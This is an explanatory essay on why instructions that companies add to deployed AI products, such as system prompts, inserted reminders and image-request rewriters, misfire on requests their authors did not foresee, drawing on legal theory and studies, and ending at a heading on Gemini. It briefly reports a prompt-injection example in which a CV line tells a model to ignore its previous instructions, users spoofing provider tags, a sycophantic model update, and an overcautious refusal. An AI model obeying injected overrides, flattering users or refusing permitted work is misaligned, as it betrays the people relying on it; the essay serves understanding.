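# Why instructions added to AI products at deployment misfire in situations their authors did not foresee

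## How instructions reach a deployed model, and what counts as a misfire

A deployment instruction is an instruction that a company adds to a trained AI model, or to the product around it, to change how the model behaves in use. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly did not call for one.

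Most of the products with this problem use large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Chat assistants and coding tools are built directly on them, and some image products use one to process requests before they reach the image generator. Companies can add instructions at several points in such a product, and where they add an instruction influences which requests it affects.

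### The path of one request

When a person asks a chat app for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, some of the instructions that shape the result are older than the app. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a base model further on examples of ideal answers, then has it answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI bases the scores partly on agreement with its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A rule taught this way is a trained guideline. It can affect the skyline picture even if its text appears nowhere in the request or the app, because every product that uses the model uses the same weights.

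The system prompt comes next. It is standing text that the model reads before the user's first message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts one at the start of every conversation in its apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The company uses it to supply current facts and encourage certain behaviours, and revises it from time to time. The version for Claude Opus 4.7, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts* in April 2026, runs to thousands of words on subjects including malware, legal advice, bullet points, emojis, eating disorders and swearing, and the model reads all of it whatever the user asks for.

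Businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface do not get that text and can write their own. In *Prompt Governance?*, a review of 287 papers on such instructions, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) call the result a "prompt stack", with the model maker's rules at the top, the developer's beneath them and the user's at the bottom. Each layer is meant to yield to the one above. The parties cannot fully see one another's rules, so a developer can write a sensible instruction without knowing what other text will accompany it.

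Instructions can also arrive during a conversation. Anthropic's April prompt lists six reminders that the company may send to the model when a classifier (a program that sorts messages by type) flags the person's message or when some other condition is met. One, for long conversations, goes at the end of the person's own message. Rules that a product adds this way are inserted policy text. Outside developers use the technique too. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, describes reminders sent on a fixed schedule or when a condition is met, to correct models that drift from their first instructions over a long run.

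Some products use request rewriting, in which a language model follows hidden instructions to change the user's request before another model carries it out. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documents this step for DALL-E 3, an image model that Microsoft offered on its Azure cloud until March 2026. The request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph describing a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Customers could read the new wording afterwards, but they could not turn the rewriting off.

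Newer products still rewrite users' image requests. In an example from OpenAI's current documentation, the user asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf." The rewriter puts the scarf on the otter, though the request didn't make clear which animal wore it, and adds a "warm, heartwarming style" that the user hadn't mentioned. Users are unlikely to mind these changes, but the image model receives both as though they were part of the request.

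### Why companies instruct a model after training

The most obvious reason to change a model's instructions rather than the model itself is speed. In April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and feeding their anger and doubts. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours even though no new training was needed.

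Text is also easy to change. Neumann and colleagues found papers that praise system prompts for quick customisation without retraining, but in other papers fine-tuning gave better results, so relying on prompts may reduce quality. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its coding tool, also warns that every line of an always-loaded instruction file takes up space in every session, relevant or not, and weakens adherence to the lines that matter.

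A line of text is also easy to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that training of GPT-5.5 began before the company found out why its models kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex, and published a command that launches Codex without that instruction.

A single model may serve both a general chat app and a coding tool, and the same behaviour can be right in one and a nuisance in the other. Companies also vary the instructions by model. The Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that it had cut its system prompt by 80% for its newest models and kept the full text for older ones (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

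This convenience can lead to instructions that apply too broadly. Neumann and colleagues note that providers often edit prompts as reactive fixes. Someone who adds a line in response to a complaint has that complaint in mind, but the model will also receive the line with many unrelated requests.

### One sequence, and no separate judge of relevance

A language model receives the system prompt, reminders and the user's message as one run of text, even though a programmer sees them as separate parts of the product. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes the process. Software places everything in the context window, a fixed-size buffer of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The network takes in the whole buffer and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again, with no checking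 step in between.

The network's input also has no built-in label for rank. In the formal account in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), the same function turns system text and user text into numbers, and no fixed tag tells them apart afterward. Some models have no separate slot for system text, so *PORTS* (2026), a study of how models choose software tools, puts it before the user's instruction for those models. Companies train models to give some sources priority over others, but this is learned behavior, which is different in kind from a conventional program's access controls.

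A model can detect whether a rule applies. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models a rule of the form "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They then copied the network's internal state, one layer at a time, from a run with a different number into the original run. In a band of middle layers, this flipped the answer almost every time. Copying the same layers from a run in which the condition still held but the two answer words were swapped had almost no effect on the answer. Those layers therefore represented whether the condition was true, and the answer word was determined later. The result met a strict test, fixed in advance, in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

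So a model can test a condition within the same computation that produces the next word. But the rule in that experiment had an explicit condition and came with eight worked examples, whereas "Show a range of people" has no explicit condition. The network has to use its training and whatever else is in the context window, which may not be much, to work out whether the instruction applies to a picture of a particular historical event. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that an assistant has only the current interaction to go on, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer.

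Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described the same gap from the author's side. When the team reviewed the tool's system prompt, they found statements that were true about 90% of the time, although the model receives them every time. One told the model always to verify changes to a user interface, which is good advice for a redesign but wastes effort when the user has asked for a quick fix to one phrase.

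Designers can take part of the decision about when a rule applies away from the model. In Claude Code, a developer can tie a rule to certain folders, and ordinary software loads the rule only when the model reads a file there. For example, a rule about database code isn't loaded during a session spent on documentation. This works when a file's path is a good guide to whether the author meant the rule to apply. It helps little with a rule about historical accuracy, because requests involving history don't correspond to a particular folder.

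A more flexible arrangement checks whether each instruction is relevant in a separate step. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) split Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing into 131 rules, each with a condition and an action. For each biased sentence, a language model judged separately whether the sentence met each rule's condition. A second call then rewrote the sentence using only the actions of the matching rules. With DeepSeek-V4 in both roles, this method fixed 68.2% of 107 sentences, against 63.5% when the prompt contained all the rules, a difference of five sentences. A second model showed a smaller difference. The experiment counted repaired sentences but not rules applied where they were irrelevant, so it is only mild evidence in favor of separate relevance checks. It does show that such checks are feasible and that the rewriting model could do without most of the rules,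 since it received an average of only 21.

### Scope and misfire

The scope of an instruction is the set of requests its author meant it to govern. Any other request is out of scope, including one the author never considered. An instruction misfires when it changes the response to an out-of-scope request in a way its author would reject.

Under that definition, an instruction that doesn't change the output hasn't misfired. The skyline request falls outside the scope of Anthropic's rules on eating disorders, but those rules misfire only if they change the picture. An instruction also hasn't misfired if it affects a response outside its scope in a way its author would welcome. For example, a rule for short paragraphs, written for chat replies, might improve a letter the user requests. An instruction's scope depends on what its author meant, which the wording may capture badly.

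Three other failures look similar to the user. In the first, the model ignores an instruction that does apply. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measured this in a very small model whose system prompt told it to answer only in French. Only 31% of its 2,048-token outputs stayed in French throughout. Increasing the weight that the network gave to the system prompt raised the figure to 94%. A misfire is closer to the opposite fault, in which an instruction has too much influence in the wrong place. The same experiments provide some evidence that correcting the first fault can worsen the second. In a slightly larger model, increasing the weight raised the share of outputs that strayed into discussing the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this was padding after the story had ended.

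In the second, an attacker overrides the instruction, which is what "prompt injection" usually means. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The recruiter's instruction was sound and applied to this case, but the candidate's text overrode it.

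The term "prompt injection" can cause confusion because developers also use "inject" for text they add themselves. Anthropic, for instance, describes files that inject instructions into Claude Code's system prompt. The company that runs the product inserts policy text, so no attacker is involved when that text misfires. Misfires and attacks both arise partly because the model receives everything as a single sequence of text. Anthropic's April prompt warns the model that users can put tags in their own messages and claim that the contents come from Anthropic.

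In the third case, the instruction's author wanted the bad result. Neumann and colleagues cite work in which people used system-level instructions to give a model malicious aims. Such an instruction works as its author intended, however harmful the outcome, and better wording would make the outcome worse.

Telling this last case from a misfire requires some evidence of what the author intended, and outsiders often have little. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate historical images, and its decision to withdraw the feature fits that account. But any company has a motive to call an embarrassing result unintended. Where the instruction is public, outsiders can compare its wording with what the company says afterwards.

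## Missing conditions and ambiguous wording

The instruction "Show a range of people" has no explicit condition, and short instructions can leave out other things too.

### The parts of an instruction

A complete instruction has four parts. The condition specifies which requests the instruction covers, and the action is what the model should do with them. Exceptions are cases that meet the condition but need different treatment. The purpose is the reason for the instruction. A fuller version of the example might read: "When the user asks for a picture of people without describing them, vary their ethnicity and sex, unless the picture shows real individuals or a particular historical setting, because users everywhere should find people like themselves in the results."

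In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a similar breakdown to audit OpenAI's Model Spec. They split the document into 405 rules, each with a precondition (when it applies) and a postcondition (what the model must then do). They also attached the examples, exceptions and advice on trade-offs needed to interpret each rule, because many apparent conflicts between rules disappear in context.

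An instruction written without a condition applies to every request the product receives. It misfires on requests where the model can carry out the action but shouldn't, such as a request for a picture of the signing of a particular treaty.

Leaving out an exception causes the same problem in fewer cases. For example, an instruction that applies whenever the user hasn't described the people in a scene also applies to a request for the signing of a historical treaty, even though we know who was there.

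An instruction can also describe the action incompletely. "Show a range of people" could mean that every picture should contain varied people, or that the people should vary from one picture to the next. The difference hardly matters for a crowd scene, but only the second reading makes sense for a portrait of one person.

Without a stated purpose, the model has little to guide it when it meets a case that the author didn't list. The opposite approach is to state only a purpose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment close to this, in which researchers trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model behaved quite well, and it detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings. But more specific principles gave the researchers better control over the behaviours they were targeting, and companies usually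 want that kind of control when they add deployment instructions.

### Over-inclusive rules

Legal philosophers studied this problem long before system prompts existed. Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for an underlying reason. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign stands in for something like "no animals that will bother the customers". The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, which the reason doesn't require, and under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude bears or pigs. A minimum driving age of sixteen has both faults, because some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't.

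Most misfires come from over-inclusive instructions. When an instruction is under-inclusive, the model does nothing special in a case where the author would have wanted it to act.

The best-known example in this literature is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. H.L.A. Hart used it in 1958 to argue that rules have a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that some people want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck looks like a core case, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

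Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller's next example was better. A railway station bans sleeping to stop people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. People can dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger is certainly asleep. In an older case from the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, a surgeon who performs an emergency operation just as clearly breaks a law against drawing blood in the streets.

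These cases show two faults that need different repairs. The word "vehicle" may or may not cover roller skates, and a definition would settle it. This is specification ambiguity, wording that allows two or more reasonable readings which require different behaviour. The surgeon has clearly drawn blood in the street, so defining "blood" won't help him. The law needs an exception or a narrower condition.

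Careful drafting reduces both faults but can't remove them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" to describe how even a precise word can become vague when something unexpected turns up. J.L. Austin gave the example of a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Schauer makes a similar point about rules, that one which fits its purpose perfectly may still fit badly in a circumstance nobody could have imagined when writing it. Many such circumstances will arise in a general-purpose chat product because people can type any request.

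### Following the words or the purpose

Schauer's 1991 article gives reasons for sticking to a rule's words even when everyone knows that this will sometimes produce a silly result. Those reasons weigh against a model letting the guide dog in, even though that might seem the obvious thing to do.

People who are allowed to set a rule aside whenever it looks wrong will sometimes do so wrongly. If strict rule-following produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions and free judgement produces ten, the strict policy is better, and pointing to one of its six mistakes doesn't refute it.

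Another reason to follow a rule as written concerns who has the right to change it. A police officer may believe, perhaps correctly, that a wiretap without a court order would do good in a particular case. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer add an exception, because deciding on exceptions is someone else's job. A company could make the same argument about its model. It may also have legal advice or reports of abuse that the model can't see. And if a model drops instructions that seem pointless, users have an incentive to argue that its instructions are pointless.

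Predictability is the most familiar argument, though Schauer thinks lawyers often overstate it. It has some force here because, if a model applies an instruction the same way every time, an engineer can reproduce a failure by repeating the request. This makes the wording easier to fix.

The main counterargument is that no author can write down every exception. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives the example of an ambulance that enters a park in an emergency despite a rule against vehicles. Nothing in the rule's wording allows this. The post attributes the exception to how people ordinarily give and receive instructions. The same emergency would excuse someone from almost any other instruction, such as an order to fetch meat for soup, so people don't bother to spell it out each time. People who write system prompts rely on this practice too, and a model that took their instructions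 strictly literally would be close to useless.

Legal theorists haven't settled the argument. Most seem to think Hart was right. A reviewer for the legal scholarship site Jotwell was convinced of this too, but agreed with Fuller after reading Schauer's 2008 article.

For AI products, the comparison between six mistakes and ten could come out either way, depending on how good the particular model's judgement is. Schauer's account of American judges suggests a workable compromise. They follow the most directly applicable rule unless a quick look reveals a strong reason against it, and they accept results that are only slightly wrong. A model working this way would drop the instruction about varied people for a named historical event but keep it in arguable cases. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. But a model can only recognise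 a strong reason against following an instruction if it has some idea of the instruction's purpose, and many instructions don't state it.

### What prompts leave out

Developers usually write a first prompt, look at some outputs, and add a line when they see something they don't like. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens to the requirements that this process leaves unstated. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they assembled 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of errors, and kept those that at least one human annotator thought important. Each main test prompt stated 10 of the 20. Scripts and model judges then checked the outputs against all 20. On a sample, the model judges agreed with humans 95.6% of the time.

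Models often met unstated requirements, and in 41.1% of cases they did so at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%. It was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, which apply only in some situations.

Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts even when those requirements were left unstated, so much of the text in the prompts was unnecessary. Models were least likely to meet unstated requirements that were conditional. Conditional requirements are also easy for developers to overlook, because a handful of sample outputs may never include the situation that triggers them.

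Yang and colleagues tested missing requirements rather than instructions that apply too broadly, so their figures don't measure how often instructions misfire. The two problems are related because an unwritten exception is a conditional requirement, such as "if the scene is historical, keep to the historical record." The low figure for conditional requirements suggests that authors shouldn't count on the model to supply exceptions. Current models probably do better, since the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the reasoning model among them, o3-mini, guessed more requirements than the smaller Llama model.

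Even if a model correctly guesses what an instruction leaves out, its next version may not. When the researchers compared successive versions of the same models, 5.9% of unstated requirements saw a drop of more than 20% in how often the model met them, almost twice the rate for stated ones. An instruction that works well can therefore start to misfire after a model update, even though the company hasn't changed its text, because the new version no longer fills in the missing exception.

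### Ambiguity in published specifications

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents are much longer than a prompt written in a hurry, and the companies revise them often, but researchers have found similar faults in them.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from an early version of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They asked five open models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, the models disagreed in more than 85% of them. One required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's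 benefit.

A missing condition probably explains part of this. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality, and the rule doesn't specify whether a response about a spreadsheet formula, for example, breaks it by not mentioning equality or satisfies it by not denying equality. One of the study's rewording experiments fits this explanation. The original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and an automated process reworded it to say that responses must not "promote or condone" them. The researchers had one model judge 5,000 conversations using 12 styles of legal interpretation. With the new wording, disagreement between the styles fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where zero means none.

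Under the new wording, any response that doesn't mention torture complies, so the rule gives a sensible result for out-of-scope requests without an added condition. He and colleagues point out that the new wording also changes the rule's meaning, because forbidding approval is different from requiring condemnation. Most of their seven human annotators didn't consider the change substantial. They also caution that a rule can produce consistent verdicts and still not match what its author wanted.

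The researchers compared each model's default verdicts with its verdicts when told to read a rule broadly or narrowly. When those two readings led to opposite answers, all five models leaned towards the broad one on average, though they leaned towards the narrow one for some rules. Schauer observes that exempting a guide dog from a ban on dogs seems to take less authority than extending the ban to bears. A model that reads rules broadly by default may be inclined to extend them instead of making exceptions. This evidence is indirect, because the models were judging finished responses rather than writing their own.

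He and colleagues also note that the training method that uses such a constitution has no explicit step to check whether a principle applies to the conversation. In one stage, the system picks a principle at random and has a model criticise a response by that standard.

A larger study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), looked for situations in which good principles conflict. The researchers randomly paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real use, then had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across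 most of the models.

The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five models. All five models broke the specification in 0.7% of requests where they largely agreed with one another, and in 9.7% of requests where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all count as violations, no answer may be acceptable under the document. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that the principle of assuming users have good intentions can conflict with safety restrictions when a request has both a legitimate use and a dangerous one.

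The judges themselves had trouble applying the text. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. The document supports two readings of this refusal. One judge approved, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back when a request runs against the user's interests. Another called it a violation, because a different passage lets users have their own material transformed even if it is sensitive.

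These requests were built to be hard, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. Xie and colleagues also object that models may disagree because their makers trained them differently, and that a flaw in the text will go unnoticed if every model happens to resolve it the same way. Their audit therefore examined the wording directly. They grouped related rules of equal rank and asked a language model to report a conflict between two rules only if it could describe a concrete situation in which both applied and no response could satisfy both.

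In one such situation, a user asks for explanatory comments on a piece of code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. The assistant has one rule against making changes the user didn't ask for and another that code meant for use should normally run. Fixing the error breaks the first rule, and leaving it breaks the second. Each rule is sensible by itself, and adding an exception to either could remove the conflict.

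The audit found 13 possible conflicts among the Model Spec's 405 rules, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing them. Outright contradictions seem to be much rarer in the Model Spec than uncertainty about how a rule applies, although the method would have missed conflicts between rules it never grouped together.

### Whether more requirements help

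Writing a missing exception into the prompt helps with that one case, but prompts tend to accumulate exceptions, and models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one. When a prompt stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Compliance with some requirements fell much more. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%, even though nothing else in the prompt obviously conflicted with it.

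*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test with more instructions, in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring the output to include a certain keyword. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then declined sharply. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored the outputs for 24 model configurations. With 10 instructions, every configuration followed at least 92% of them. With 500, the best followed 69% and the worst about 7%. These outputs date from 2025, so today's best models may handle more instructions before their performance declines.

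Instructions in real prompts are more complex and varied than keyword rules. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all models showed a distinct drop in compliance once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. *AGENTIF* (2025) found that compliance in tasks for AI agents generally declined as instructions got longer and included more constraints. The decline can be very uneven. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when it was the only instruction and 20% of the time when five others accompanied it. Claude 3.5's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

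Part of the decline comes from conflicting instructions. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) scored how much the instructions in a prompt conflicted and found that rising conflict was an important reason for falling performance. Some of the decline is also simple multiplication. If a model follows each instruction 98% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it will follow all of ten instructions in 82% of responses and all of fifty in only 36%.

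Writing an exception into a prompt may not prevent a misfire, because the model can neglect the exception like any other instruction. Suppose a prompt contains a broad rule near the top and an exception several hundred lines later. If the model follows the rule but overlooks the exception, the user gets the same result as if nobody had written the exception. None of these studies tested this directly. They counted how often models carried out stated requirements, without separating general rules from their exceptions.

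An added instruction can also damage work it was never meant to affect. The review *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites a case in which a requirement about the answer's format cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 93% to 27%. It also reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. Repetition would help a model follow an exception it had overlooked, but it would also strengthen a rule that was too broad.

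Selecting which requirements to state in a prompt seems to work better than stating them all. Yang and colleagues used a search procedure to find which requirements were worth including. The resulting prompts were 41% to 45% shorter and met 3.8% more of the full set of requirements. The procedure tended to drop formatting rules and other general rules that the model would have followed anyway, which leaves more room for conditions and exceptions that the model wouldn't have guessed. Putting a condition in the same sentence as the rule it limits is another simple precaution, since the model then can't read one without the other, though it may still misapply the condition.

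### Why testing misses rare requests

A company could try to find the missing conditions by testing before release. This is difficult because out-of-scope requests can be a small percentage of all requests and still be numerous once the product is in use.

Suppose 0.2% of requests fall outside an instruction's scope. A product that receives one million requests a day will get 2,000 such requests. If the company tests the instruction on 300 requests drawn at random from real traffic, the chance that the test includes no out-of-scope requests is 0.998^300, or about 55%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company needs to test about 1,500 requests.

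A test can include an out-of-scope request without revealing a misfire. If the instruction spoils the responses to only one in ten of these requests, the product will still produce 200 bad responses a day, but the company will need to test about 15,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Someone also has to notice that the response is wrong, which is easy with an absurd picture but harder with advice that has become a little too cautious.

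Test sets that authors write usually do worse than random ones. An author who forgot about historical scenes when writing the instruction is likely to forget them again when writing the tests, because both are based on the same assumptions about how people will use the product. If the author includes out-of-scope requests at a tenth of their real rate, a set of 300 has only about a 6% chance of containing one, compared with 45% for a random set of the same size. If the author has never thought of the category, the chance is zero, whatever the size of the set.

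Engineers who write rules for how machines communicate have the same problem. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) explains that a reviewer can search a document for a contradiction or a vague term, but a missing case leaves no keyword to search for. A reviewer can find one only by picking a specific situation and checking what the text requires in it, and there are far too many possible situations to check one by one.

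Once someone has a category in mind, searching for it can be faster than random sampling. A tester who thinks of historical scenes can write 50 of them in an afternoon. At the rate above, random sampling would need about 25,000 requests to collect that many, if historical scenes made up all of the out-of-scope traffic. To find categories that nobody has thought of, a company needs a source of cases other than the author. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes one method. Models from several vendors apply a written policy to real conversations from a product. When they disagree, another step traces the disagreement to a section of the policy and drafts a correction for a person to review. The models need to come from different vendors because models from one family share biases and may all misread a sentence in the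 same way.

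## Image products that rewrite the user's request

Some of the best-documented misfires come from image products, because most people notice when a picture of a famous event is wrong, and a few products let developers read the rewritten request.

### From the user's words to the picture

A developer asked DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model, for a picture of a child named Kate mixing pizza dough in a colourful kitchen with her friends. A language model with hidden instructions rewrote the request before it reached the image model. The rewrite changed Kate to "a jubilant Caucasian girl who shall remain anonymous" and gave each of her four friends a different ethnicity (Hispanic, South Asian, Black or Middle Eastern). The developer posted the result on OpenAI's forum in a thread called *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*

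The rewriting model takes the user's request, u, and the hidden instruction, h, and produces a new prompt, r = R(u, h). The image model then produces a picture, x = G(r, ε), where ε is random noise that makes each picture different. Because the image model doesn't receive u, it can't restore a detail that the rewriter dropped or distinguish a detail that the rewriter added from one that the user wanted. The rewriter might turn "a South Asian girl making pizza" and "a girl making pizza" into the same r.

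A better image model wouldn't solve this. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that follows its prompt faithfully will reproduce whatever the rewriter put there. Only the rewriter has both the instruction and the request, so any check on whether the instruction suits the request has to happen at that step.

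A small addition to an image request can change much of the picture. In an example from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man's ethnicity and the scenery behind him.

### The bias that rewriting was meant to correct

Short requests leave most of a picture unspecified. When a request doesn't describe a person's appearance, the image model generates whatever appearance its training made most likely.

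OpenAI saw the result when it gave an early version of DALL-E 3 to a small group of users. The people in the images they generated tended to be white, young and female. The company also noticed a general tendency towards a Western point of view.

Rewriting prompts was appealing because it could make pictures more varied without retraining the image model. The model already followed specific descriptions fairly well. If a prompt gave someone's ethnicity, the picture usually showed it, so OpenAI could have ChatGPT write more varied descriptions.

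### DALL-E 2 and the unfinished signs

OpenAI had already tried a cruder version of this. In July 2022, it announced a technique for DALL-E 2 that applied to requests, such as "firefighter", that described a person without giving race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

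Users submitted unfinished prompts and found that DALL-E 2 was adding words to them. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman and the word "FEMALE". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes the same trick by the Twitter user Andy Baio, whose signs included the words "Africa" and "Asian".

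OpenAI's system had apparently added a word to the end of each request, and the image model had treated it as the text of the sign. A spokesperson then told New Scientist that the company did modify "underspecified" prompts. When a request described a generic person, the system added a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population.

These requests met OpenAI's condition, since they described a person and gave neither race nor gender. The fault was in the action that followed, because a word that describes a person in one sentence can mean something else at the end of another. An exception for historical scenes, for example, wouldn't have helped here.

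Offert and Phan also criticized the approach itself, arguing that OpenAI had fixed the user instead of the model. The AI ethics researcher Casey Fiesler told The Daily Beast that the technique was "a band-aid". Fiesler accepted that it made the results less biased, but the model's defaults hadn't changed.

### DALL-E 3's rewriting rules

With DALL-E 3, a language model wrote a whole new description. In principle, it could fit its additions to the request, and OpenAI's system card describes a rule under which the system changes a prompt only if the prompt leaves too much open.

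The wording users extracted was much broader. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces a text that anyone could get by asking ChatGPT. OpenAI hadn't confirmed it, but different accounts received the same text, which suggests it wasn't a hallucination. One rule began "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people" and required the rewriter to specify each person's descent and gender. It made exceptions for memes, the origins of fictional characters and people who aren't visible, but not for historical scenes. It also called for choices "grounded in reality", but the example that followed was about occupations.

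The rewriting instructions made no provision for families either. In another forum thread, *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a developer described testing a journaling app with a childhood memory of a burst water pipe on a farm. The rewriter made the boy Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father black and his younger brother white. A rule applied to each person separately can produce descriptions that are acceptable individually but make an improbable family together. The developer conceded that the original prompt hadn't specified anyone's race, or even the country, and thought the finished picture showed little of this variety anyway.

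Another extracted rule required the rewriter to replace named people with generic descriptions that revealed only their gender and physique, and to change titles such as "king" and "Pope" to "public figure" and "religious figure". If a rewriter followed both rules strictly, it would remove the name that established a historical person's appearance and then choose an ancestry for the anonymous figure. In practice, the rewriter didn't always do this. In OpenAI's published examples, Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician", while LeBron James became a professional basketball player of no stated race.

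Users in the pizza thread quoted another version of the diversity rule, which required the rewriter to use all descents with equal probability. Its six examples included both "Caucasian" and "White", so a rewriter that chose evenly among them would make a third of the people white wherever the scene was set. Baum and Villasenor (2024) observe in *Rendering misrepresentation* that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the people typical of each city.

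OpenAI knew about some of these faults before launch. Its system card warns that rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, and describes early versions that added people to scenes or gave human features to nonhuman things. In one case, the system added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a palace of "tiny potato kings".

OpenAI had also tested a second rewriting step. On an internal scale that is only useful for comparisons, the original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. When a specially trained model rewrote the prompt again, the score rose to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the revised instructions but without the second step, citing trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience. The scale combined several kinds of desired behaviour, so the scores don't show how many misfires the extra step would have prevented.

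Despite the word "ALL", the rewriter also missed requests that the rule should have covered. In tests in March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor found that "a group of rich people" led it to write "a diverse group", but "rich people" didn't. Even with the word "diverse" in the prompt, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. A user therefore couldn't predict when the rule would take effect from its wording.

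Some developers in the pizza thread still thought the rule was worth having. One called it "the least bad option" until training data improved, and considered the occasional South Asian dark elf a minor drawback.

### Gemini's two faults

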